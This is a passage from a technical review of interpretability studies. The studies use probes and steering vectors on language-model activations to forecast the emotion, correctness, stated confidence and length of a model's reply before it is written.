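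When Hollowell centred the real scores in this way, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 for all 12 scenarios. Random guessing among the 171 emotions would do this for about one of the 12. The top 15 is a loose standard, but requiring first place is harsh because the list contains near-duplicates such as "afraid" and "scared", whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.987. A more serious problem is that Hollowell introduced the centred scoring only after the strict test had failed, and so treats the result as a clue rather than a finding. The averages also came from the 12 test scenarios. A tool that reads one user's prompt would need averages from a separate set of prompts, measured in advance at the same token of the same model.

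Switching from projections to cosine similarities would not help, because it divides all the scores for a message by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Subtracting each message's average across emotions also leaves the order unchanged, and Hollowell found that it made no difference.

Offsets can also make two sets of readings look more alike than they are. In the follow-up, Hollowell used one set of 171 vectors to read 500 neutral dialogues in the base and chat versions of each model. The two versions' average readings correlated at 0.997 or higher for every model size. Much of this agreement came from the models' average activations. After Hollowell subtracted these averages, the correlation was 0.83 for the smallest model, −0.12 for the middle one and 0.95 for the largest.

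Offsets shared by the readings at the colon and in the reply could have inflated the 0.87 correlation in the original experiment, as a constantly high "loving" reading would.

Hollowell's test does not settle this, because it took its readings at the last token of the user's message and did not compare them with a reply. Hollowell notes that this position was also the weaker one in the original study, with a correlation of 0.59. But that figure measures how well a reading predicts the reply, not how well it identifies the emotion in a scenario, so it only partly explains the failure. A proper repeat would not require a chat model, because a researcher could give the base model a transcript with "Human" and "Assistant" labels and take the reading at the colon after "Assistant", as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their own base model.

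A different rebuild did better on a similar test. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, made a full set of vectors for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and took readings at the last token of 12 scenarios. The intended emotion ranked first in nine. However, Hong ranked only the 12 emotions that the scenarios were meant to convey, so no unrelated emotion with a high offset could rank first. The amount of material may also matter, since a smaller trial with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories got six right, according to Hong's summary, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*.

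Hong also repeated the test in which only a number in the prompt changes, such as the dose of Tylenol. As the number rose, the reading moved in the expected direction in 19 of the 24 combinations of six prompts and four emotions. This supports the original claim that the readings follow meaning as well as wording. The offset problem doesn't affect this test, because it compares each vector's readings only with other readings from the same vector.

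The steering results were much less similar to Claude's. In Hong's model, as in Claude, activities with higher "hostile" readings tended to get lower ratings, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.74 respectively. But when Hong steered with 35 emotions, only three moved the ratings in the expected direction. Steering with "content" lowered them by 4.6 points on average, whereas steering Claude with "blissful" had raised them by 212. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, because pleasant emotions sharply lowered the ratings of unsafe activities. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* reports a smaller trial on the same Llama model in which all ten emotions tested moved the ratings in the expected direction.

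### What the vectors respond to

A vector named "joyful" might respond to something other than joy. To check, Hollowell ran Gemma over 47,274 documents, including chat logs and web text, and found the token that scored highest on each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The number of mismatches may be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other 81 tokens fitted their emotions. Even in documents that contained the emotion word itself, that word scored highest in only 9 of 148 cases.

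The emotion vectors peaked on such tokens less often than random directions, which did so 66% of the time. Many of the numbers were digits in placeholders that replace people's names in the chat logs, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", and the text around the peak was often emotional. Models also often store sentiment at names and punctuation marks, so a peak on punctuation is not an argument against reading a model at the Assistant colon.

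Most of the top passages for the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors had no relevant emotional content, and one was a patent for a combustion engine. Closely related vectors often responded to the same text. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token, and the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors, 320 in all, had only 72 distinct peaks. A display could reasonably report "fear" from such readings, but they give little basis for distinguishing "frightened" from "scared".

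Hollowell also tested how much the network's layers contribute by building emotion vectors using only the table in which the model looks up each token, without running any layers. The vectors' main axis still correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" were already close together. The pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions matched the pattern at layer 31 with a score of 0.88, where 1 means identical, which is about as good a match as the first 12 layers achieve. Arousal was the exception, with a correlation of 0.18 in the table and 0.67 at layer 31.

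The table gave similar results in all six models of the follow-up. Hollowell also split the follow-up's story premises into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half with the same emotion in the other. Matching by plain word counts succeeded about 88% of the time. The stories never name their emotion, but stories about fear evidently share enough other vocabulary to identify it. A map of emotions that resembles the human one is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred anything about a situation. Tests that keep the wording nearly constant, such as the one with Tylenol doses, are more informative.

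### Different stories, different settings

Hollowell kept the original recipe on purpose. Other researchers have changed parts of it, and their results show which findings depend on it.

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) varied the stories used to build the vectors. They had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set with nine stories per emotion, then built vectors for both models from both sets. The best correlations with valence were between 0.72 and 0.83 in every combination, but the correlations with arousal depended on which model had written the stories. Neither model exceeded 0.21 with the Apertus stories, while they reached 0.45 and 0.41 with the Gemma stories. Because both models did better with the Gemma stories, the advantage does not come from a model reading its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect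 that the Gemma stories contain more bodily signs of excitement or calm, but they have not tested this.

The best layer for reading valence also differed between the two models. In Apertus the valence correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaked early, and with the Apertus stories it had fallen almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 at the end. Reading two thirds of the way through, as is usual, would have missed the peak. The valence information was probably still there, since the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little across those layers, but it no longer lay along the main axis. A probe fitted to valence ratings might still have found it.

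Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 21 emotion categories. For each model, Jeong made a table of how similar each pair of emotions was, then correlated the tables. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across five model families, so the models arrange emotions in much the same way when measured with the same method.

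Changing the method had a far larger effect than changing the model. Jeong had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write emotional text and took the vectors from their activations as they wrote. Changing eight settings, including the number of samples, the layer, and the token at which to read, reduced agreement within a single model to about 0.02 or 0.03, which is practically none. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory, alone cut agreement to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Going above 16 bits seems to matter little, since Hollowell got almost identical vectors from Gemma at 16 and 32 bits. So "calm" readings from different studies may have little in common, even in the same model.

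Layer choice alone can make the vectors nearly useless. In Jeong's earlier study, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), the average cosine similarity between emotion vectors in a 24-layer model was 0.36 at layer 12, but 0.96 at layer 6 and 0.93 at layer 24. At 0.96, the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so a message that scores high on one will score high on the rest.

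Jeong found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B behaved in nearly opposite ways on a test of compliance, even though their emotion tables correlated at 0.81. Qwen gave way more easily on matters of belief but followed procedures less consistently. Two models can therefore represent emotions alike and still respond differently to the same user, so a forecast that works for one needs testing again on the other.

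All these vectors come from short passages prepared for the purpose, many of them by other models. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, instead used Reddit comments that human readers had labelled with an emotion. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to classify the comments, then trained a separate probe to tell each pair of emotions apart. The more accurate the probe, the further apart they placed the two emotions on a map. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. These results are useful support for the Claude study because they come from different text and a different method. But Choi and Weber built the maps only from comments that the models had classified correctly, about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. The maps therefore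 don't show how the models represent comments they misclassify, and a model could easily misclassify a user's message too.

The maps were also slightly curved. Neutral comments sat at the point of a V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Psychologists have found the same shape in human ratings. A single straight direction cannot fully capture a V, but Choi and Weber found that the curvature was modest and that straight lines were a good approximation.

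### The user's emotion and the tone of the reply

Most of these studies detect emotion in text the model has already processed. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) tracked the user's emotion into the model's reply. They assembled about 400,000 short posts, some from Reddit and some written or rewritten by a model, and sorted them into six emotions and a neutral class. Then they trained small neural networks as probes to identify the class from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

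In Qwen3-8B, the probe identified the user's emotion correctly 76.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the post, and 80.6% when it ended with the markers that introduce the assistant's turn, which is where a forecast would be made. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time, so the emotion is easy to read at either point. However, the labels came from a model and are imperfect. For example, one post labeled as sad tells someone "you're amazing!!"

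To see how long the signal lasts, Zhang and Zhong had Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B reply to the posts, and trained another probe to name the user's emotion from the activation at any token of the reply. The probe could still name the emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear stayed readable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. The probe may have inferred the emotion from the sympathy, reassurance or congratulations that a reply usually contains by the hundredth token, rather than from a record of the user's mood in the model. Zhang and Zhong did not compare the probe with a prediction from the reply's words alone, which would have shown how much the activations add.

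The user's emotion was also a poor guide to the emotion of the reply. Zhang and Zhong had a larger model label the emotion of each reply. With no special instructions, Qwen3-4B answered 81% of joyful posts joyfully, but only 18% of angry posts angrily and 14% of disgusted posts with disgust. For the same posts, adding the instruction "You are very emotional" raised the share of sad posts that received a sad reply from 56% to 95% and lowered the share of neutral posts that received a neutral reply from 83% to 21%. A probe that correctly identified the user's emotion would have given the same forecast with and without the instruction. An activation at the end of the prompt can reflect both the instruction and the post, but a researcher would have to train the probe on the emotion of the replies to use that information.

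## Forecasting whether an answer will be right, and how sure it will sound

Correctness is easier to check than tone because a program can compare a factual answer with a key. Researchers have therefore tested forecasts of correctness on tens of thousands of questions, whereas the main experiment on tone in Claude used eight prompts. The word "confidence" causes difficulty because it can mean the chance that the answer is right, how sure the reply sounds, or how much the model's answers would vary if it were asked repeatedly.

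### One question, three kinds of confidence

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, asked Llama 3.1 ten times which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding. The answer is the Clangers, from a British children's programme, but every reply amounted to "I don't know". The chance of a right answer was therefore close to zero, and the replies sounded very unsure. The spread in meaning across the replies was also zero, although a small spread normally suggests that an answer is right. If the model had named a different programme each time without hedging, its chance of being right would have been just as low, but its spread and expressed confidence would both have been high.

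The usual measure of spread is semantic entropy. As Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, researchers sample about ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_k ln p_k)

where p_1 to p_k are the shares of the answers in each of the k groups. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. When Ji and colleagues asked when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers, the replies fell into groups of four, three, one, one and one, which gives 1.42. The group of four consisted of refusals. The group of three contained both 1954 and 1955, so the grouping is only approximate.

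A probe can estimate any of the three quantities, depending on the labels used to train it.

### From self-assessment to probes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed that Anthropic's models could estimate their own uncertainty about multiple-choice answers. They also fine-tuned models to predict, without seeing a proposed answer, whether they would get a question right. According to *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), this worked satisfactorily but struggled with new kinds of task. The 2022 work was hard to repeat because the models were proprietary and the code was not public.

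Kossen and colleagues predicted the spread of a model's answers. They reasoned that spread is a property of the model itself, so it should be easier to find in the activations than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. They sampled ten answers to each question, used them to label the question as high or low in entropy, and fitted a logistic regression probe to predict that label. The labelling requires no answer key. The probes' AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95 across four question sets and several models when they used activations from the end of the answer, and only slightly lower when they used activations from the last token of the prompt.

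Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, a question set with many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe can do well just by recognising the format. A better check was to give Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates fell too, although the probe had not been trained on questions with such passages.

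Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers. For short answers to kinds of questions missing from the training data, the probes' AUROC was about 0.08 to 0.10 higher than that of probes trained directly on correctness. But this comparison and the check with added passages both used activations from the end of the answer, so neither is evidence about predictions made before the model answers.

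Ji and colleagues later tested how well such a probe could predict hallucinations, meaning false answers given as fact, in Llama 3.1 8B. Using activations from the last token of the question, the probe had an AUROC of 0.67 on TriviaQA (a large set of trivia questions), 0.70 on PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame), and only 0.54 on NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google). Using activations from the end of the answer instead raised the AUROC to 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.61 on NQ-Open, but made no real difference on PopQA. A pre-reply estimate of spread was therefore a fairly weak predictor of error in this model.

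### A direction for correctness

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tried to predict correctness, in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three sample questions with answers, followed by a new question. The researchers stored the activations at the end of the new question, had the model answer by always choosing its most probable next token, and marked the answer right or wrong.

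Their probe is a difference-of-means vector, which runs from the average activation on questions the model answered wrongly to the average on questions it answered correctly. They measured each projection from the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score puts an activation on the "correct" side. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model and other TriviaQA questions to fit the direction. Only 160 questions were needed for a reasonably good direction, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

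They then applied the trivia direction to five other sets of questions without refitting it, and compared it with two alternatives. One was a text baseline, a classifier that received only a numerical summary of the question's wording from a separate OpenAI model. It had learned from the same trivia questions which ones each model got right. The other was stated confidence: the researchers asked each model for the percentage chance that it could answer the question correctly. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

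| Questions | Correctness direction | Text baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (held-out questions) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the wording of the question was enough to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A more flexible text baseline, built from decision trees, did even better, scoring between 0.83 and 0.90 and beating the direction in all six models. The direction outperformed the text baselines when the questions were about other subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text baselines had learned cues specific to trivia, while the activations contain a more general signal of the model's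 own ability.

The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison changed the method as well as the input. A difference of means is a very simple predictor, and simple predictors often carry over to new data better than flexible ones. Applying a difference of means to the text summaries would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the activations.

Stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, and in some models it was no better than guessing on most question sets. Small chat models tend to give nearly the same number every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was an exception on arithmetic, where its stated confidence scored 0.913 and the direction scored 0.835. Asking a model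 how confident it is may therefore compare better with using the direction as models improve.

### Where the direction fails

The direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetical correctness separately. But the same direction worked well on arithmetic problems such as 531 times 955, so the trouble seems to be with problems that take several steps. The prompts also made the word problems unusually hard, because their examples gave only the final number, which encouraged the models to answer without working through the steps. The models solved between 11% and 44% of the problems. The result is weak evidence about a chatbot that works through a problem before answering.

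The activations may still have contained useful information about these problems, since a direction fitted to GSM8K itself classified about 66% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. Directions fitted to the smaller question sets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them reflect cues specific to one subject.

Even where the trivia direction ranks questions well, its cut-off between "probably right" and "probably wrong" may not work for other subjects. On the questions about cities, Ministral 8B's AUROC was 0.84, but a cut-off chosen on trivia classified only 50% of cases correctly. Fitting both the direction and the cut-off to questions about cities raised this to 77%. A tool that labelled answers as likely or unlikely to be right would therefore need adjusting for each subject, which would be difficult in a chatbot because users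 often change subject.

### "I don't know" and the pull of familiar names

Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to use a set format. The activations for those questions lay at the low end of the direction, below the activations for questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also represents confidence, and that a model says "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

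Part of this pattern follows from the method, because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the direction. That doesn't explain why these questions scored lower than questions the model failed in other ways. But an "I don't know" is both unsure and counted as wrong, so it can't show whether the direction tracks correctness or expressed confidence. Answers that are confident but wrong, or hesitant but right, would distinguish the two.

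The most extreme scores for Mistral 7B suggest another explanation, that the direction may partly measure how familiar the person is. Among the questions about birth years that the model answered correctly, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. One of the highest scores among the wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth the model put in 1892 instead of 1882.

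Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal signals will look alike for right and wrong answers when the same process of recall produces both. For example, a model may learn a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago. That link can lead to the correct answer that he studied there or the wrong answer that he was born there.

To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B to complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, because a change that large meant the model relied heavily on the name. The model gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated wrong answers and 7,381 other wrong answers.

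Existing methods of detecting hallucinations were worse at detecting associated errors, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.69, than other errors, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Training the model to refuse showed a similar gap. It learned to refuse only 33% of the questions that led to associated errors, compared with 82% of those that led to other errors.

Cheang and colleagues sorted the answers using the model's internal workings, so some similarity between right answers and associated errors is to be expected. They acknowledge this for attention, but note that disturbing other parts of the computation, such as the activation at the last token, also affected the two groups similarly. Associated errors made up only about 16% of all errors, but they were concentrated on well-known subjects. For the most popular third of subjects, the model was right 52% of the time, made associated errors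 14% of the time and made other errors 34% of the time. Since people often ask about well-known subjects, a correctness forecast could miss many of the mistakes that matter to them.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so a probe that reads its activations at the end of the prompt has to predict whether the answer will be right before any of that reasoning exists. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on mathematics and programming. They fitted logistic regressions to activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, including the markers that open the assistant's turn.

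Unlike Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they trained the probes on the kinds of problem they wanted to predict, and this worked much better. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the average AUROC over three sets of problems was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a baseline that used the frequencies of words in the problem. Success in mathematics is therefore at least partly predictable, even though the trivia direction failed on word problems. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B, a linear probe scored only 0.68, while counting the words in the problem scored 0.73.

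GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much it reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled five answers to each mathematics problem, took the most common one, and predicted whether it would be right:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe (AUROC) | Flexible probe (AUROC) | Word frequencies (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
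| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned more, it solved more problems, but the linear forecast got worse. The flexible probe, a small neural network, seems to make up for most of this decline at high effort, and the researchers suggest the information is still there in a less linear form. These averages are noisy. One of the three sets, a 2025 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and the model got just two wrong at high effort.

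A larger test on nearly 3,000 competition problems also found a decline, and its results make recovering the signal look less likely. The probes predicted how often the model would solve each problem, and the researchers scored them by rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the outcomes. The linear probe's correlation fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the flexible probe's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. One likely reason is that when the model reasons more, its success depends more on steps it has yet to take, including whether it detects its own mistakes.

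The same activations were a much better guide to how difficult people find a problem. A linear probe predicted difficulty ratings derived from students' results with a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 at every level of effort. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer workings for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so longer workings are not a good sign that the answer will be wrong.

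Forecasts of this quality can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to the option, out of five, with the best balance of predicted success and cost. Three of the options were GPT-OSS-20B at different levels of effort. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this matched the strongest option's 92% accuracy and cost about 70% less. Such a system only needs to be right on average, but a user who sees a forecast wants to know whether one particular answer will be right.

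Some of a model's choices may be easier to forecast than the correctness of its answers, which also depends on facts about the world. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict, before a reasoning model's visible reasoning began, whether it would call an outside tool. Steering the model along the same signal changed both its reasoning and its choice.

### Reading how sure the reply will sound

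Ji and colleagues came closest to forecasting how confident an answer will sound. They asked three chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to answer factual questions in one sentence and to hedge if unsure. A larger model rated how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then built a difference-of-means vector between the questions answered most hesitantly and those answered most decisively, using activations at the last token of each question.

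From the middle layers onwards, these two groups of questions formed separate clusters. Directions from different question sets were similar, and steering along them made answers more or less hesitant in all three models. The direction can therefore be read before the reply and has some influence on how the reply sounds. But the clusters contain only the extremes, and most questions lie between them. Ji and colleagues note that the models' normal output rarely included answers that sounded unsure but weren't refusals. For ordinary questions, the direction may mostly distinguish answering from declining to answer.

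Hesitancy matched the spread of answers only loosely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. It was higher in the 70-billion-parameter version, between 0.49 and 0.71. Hallucinations were common where the answers varied widely but sounded sure. Combining pre-reply probes for spread and for hesitancy improved hallucination forecasts in Llama 3.1 8B, raising the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.54 to 0.57 on NQ-Open.

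Ji and colleagues then steered the model towards hesitancy when its answers varied more than its tone suggested. On NQ-Open, this cut confident hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B from 40.2% to 26.2% of replies, while pushing the activations in random directions cut them only to 35.2%, so the hesitancy direction clearly matters there. On TriviaQA, steering cut them from 23.3% to 19.0%, and random pushes cut them to 20.1%. Much of the benefit on TriviaQA therefore came simply from disturbing the model.

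In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied confidence that a model states as a number. In Qwen 2.5 7B, linear probes at the last token of the prompt had an R-squared of 0.55 for predicting how often the model would answer a question correctly, and 0.85 for predicting the confidence it would state. The two probe directions were almost at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

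The 0.85 is less impressive as a forecast than it looks, because the prompt asked only for a confidence score, so the reply was just the number the probe was predicting. The accuracy probe used a prompt that asked only for an answer, which could explain some of the difference between the directions. The similarity between the two directions also depends on the method. With differences of means instead of fitted probes, it was up to 0.26 under the confidence-only prompt, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. A confidence direction learned with one kind of prompt may therefore be misleading with another.

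*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines whether a model that rates its confidence after answering computes the rating only when asked for it, or earlier. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions in a few words and then rated its confidence by choosing a category. The researchers compared three places in the text: the colon just before the answer, the line break just after it, and the colon where the rating would appear.

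Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but in later layers, 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model forms an assessment right after the answer, before any request for a rating, and retrieves it later. In another test, the researchers replaced the line-break activation in a high-confidence case with one from a low-confidence case about a different question. This lowered the rating, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the same.

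Steering at the colon before the answer, by contrast, had no effect on the rating. A linear probe at the colon predicted the rating with an R-squared of about 0.2, compared with about 0.75 at the line break. Another analysis in the paper gives 0.38 for one layer at the line break, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The main pattern also appeared with mathematics and general-knowledge questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In these experiments, most of what determines the stated confidence can be read from the activations only after the model has written its answer.

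These results fit together if confidence is easier to predict the sooner it appears in the reply. Stated confidence is easy to read from the activations when the model is about to write it, but hard when an answer comes first. Hesitancy falls somewhere in between, because a refusal or an "I'm not sure" often comes at the start of a reply. None of the three studies tested whether a reading taken before the reply can predict a doubt that appears only in the fourth paragraph of a long answer.

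Internal confidence also affects whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, reports that models declined fewer questions when steered towards higher confidence and more when steered towards lower confidence. The confidence that models stated in a separate run helped predict when they would decline, but it was worse than their token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A reading of expressed confidence could therefore help predict whether a model will decline to answer, even if it is a poor guide to accuracy.

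A user who correctly forecasts that a reply will contain "very likely" still has to find out how often that model is right when it uses the phrase. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares the probabilities that people attach to words such as "possible" and "likely" with how often models' answers containing those words are right, and finds substantial differences.

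## Forecasting the length, format and rhyme of a reply

A program can count the tokens in a reply or check whether two words rhyme, so researchers can grade forecasts of a reply's form without human judges. Dong and colleagues tried the widest range of such forecasts. In later studies, researchers tested some of them more strictly and also checked whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Rhyme suits that check well because a researcher can swap one rhyme for another inside the model and see how the line ends.

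### Six forecasts from one prompt

Dong and colleagues used four small chat models released in 2023 and 2024 (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B), along with the base version of each. They tried to forecast six properties of the replies:

| Property to forecast | The model's task | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer an ordinary chat request | – |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem in numbered steps | – |
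| Which animal appears | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | 25% |
| Which option it picks | Explain briefly, then choose one of five answers | 20% |
| Whether the option is right | Analyse an exam question, then choose an answer | 50% |
| Whether its verdict is right | Discuss a factual claim, then support it or express doubt | 50% |

To keep the forecasts from being trivial, the researchers excluded stories that named the animal in the first two words and replies that opened with the chosen option. They kept only the four most common animals for each model. The prompts already fixed the format of the mathematics replies, so the second forecast is about how many steps a solution has, not whether the model will use steps.

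Dong and colleagues used small neural networks with one hidden layer as probes, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. They chose the probe size and the language model's layer by grid search, trying every combination and keeping the best. Performance stopped improving at about 16 hidden units for length and steps, 32 for animals and options, and 8 for whether an answer or verdict was right. Length and steps were easiest to read in the middle of the language model and animals and options towards the end, while correctness was about equally readable everywhere after the first few layers. Anyone building a tool would have to repeat the grid search for each property and each model.

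The chat models' predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones, and the base models' predictions correlated less strongly. The other four forecasts beat random guessing. Most of the scores appear only in graphs, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) repeats the animal forecast and gives figures. In Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which is close to accuracy when the classes are evenly sized, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Qwen3 8B and 32B came close to 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5.

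When Dong and colleagues tested the probes on a different dataset for the same task, such as another collection of stories, the forecasts got worse but stayed better than chance. This makes it less likely that the probes had only learned patterns specific to one dataset. The study compared the probes with random guessing but not with forecasts made from the text alone, so it does not show that the activations were needed. For example, a program could learn from the words of a request that an essay usually gets a longer reply than a definition.

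Larger models gave better forecasts of length and animals than smaller models of the same family, in sizes up to 72 billion parameters. The pattern did not hold across families.

### The dip in the middle of a reply

Dong and colleagues next applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the reply itself, stopping before the word that revealed the animal. Accuracy began high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. It followed the same U shape for forecasts of whether the model would answer a medical question correctly. Their explanation is that a model starts with an outline of the whole reply, then deals with local wording, and that the accumulated text eventually makes the outcome clear.

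The probes may do worst in the middle of a reply simply because they saw few training examples from there. The researchers enlarged the training data with examples cut off a few tokens before the animal's name or the chosen option, so many of the activations may have come from the start of replies or from just before the crucial word, and few from between. The added examples also mean that the headline scores may mix readings taken before the reply with readings taken well into it.

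Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens. The base models' estimates had almost no relation to the real lengths, even with worked examples. The chat models did slightly better, and the probes did much better than either. The researchers conclude that the activations hold information about length that the models cannot report. However, the comparison somewhat favored the probes, which had trained on many replies of known length, while the chat models had no such practice. The models also made their estimates in a separate run with a different prompt, and the researchers compared these estimates with the length of the original reply.

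All the replies came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one reply for the forecast to match. Chatbots normally sample tokens instead, and Dong and colleagues suggest averaging over about ten sampled replies to allow for this.

### How close a length forecast gets

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, did use sampled replies, and they measured how much of the error was down to chance. They fitted linear probes to activations at the last token of the prompt in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. As a yardstick they took the median length of the test replies, which is the best single guess for all of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average errors in tokens were:

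| Task | Same guess every time | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 166.3 | 115.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions with reasoning | 204.2 | 117.2 |
| Long reasoning problems | 212.2 | 141.7 |
| Trivia | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| Counting up to a given number | 150.2 | 29.7 |
| Counting down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 |

Across all three models, the probe's error on the five ordinary tasks was 12% to 43% lower than that of the constant guess, but its forecasts were still rough. On the multiple-choice questions, it typically missed by 117 tokens, or perhaps 90 words. Even when the model only had to count up to a number stated in the prompt, which fixes the length exactly, the forecast was off by about 30 tokens.

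For the school mathematics problems, Merzouk and colleagues then drew ten replies to each prompt. Guessing the length of each reply from the median of the other nine gave an average error of 34.8 tokens. No forecast made from the prompt could do much better, since the activations at the end of the prompt are the same for all ten replies. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens closes 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and that limit. A text baseline that used only the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5 tokens and closed 34% of the gap. The prompt's length and words therefore account for about half of the probe's advantage over the constant guess.

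*Robust Length Prediction* (2026) accounts for random variation in reply length by grading each forecast against the median length of 16 replies to the same prompt. This fairly tests whether a forecast describes the typical reply, but the single reply a user receives may be longer or shorter.

A better text baseline might narrow the gap, but *Scout Before You Route* (2026) suggests that some of it would remain. That study used a probe on a small language model's activations to predict how long several *other* models' replies to each problem would be. The probe beat every other pre-reply estimator in the comparison, including some built on dedicated text-embedding models. Its success also shows that a reply's length depends partly on the problem, regardless of which model answers it. When the study used its forecasts to choose the cheapest suitable model, the part of the length common to all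 the models was enough to achieve 42% to 68% of the saving, depending on the problems.

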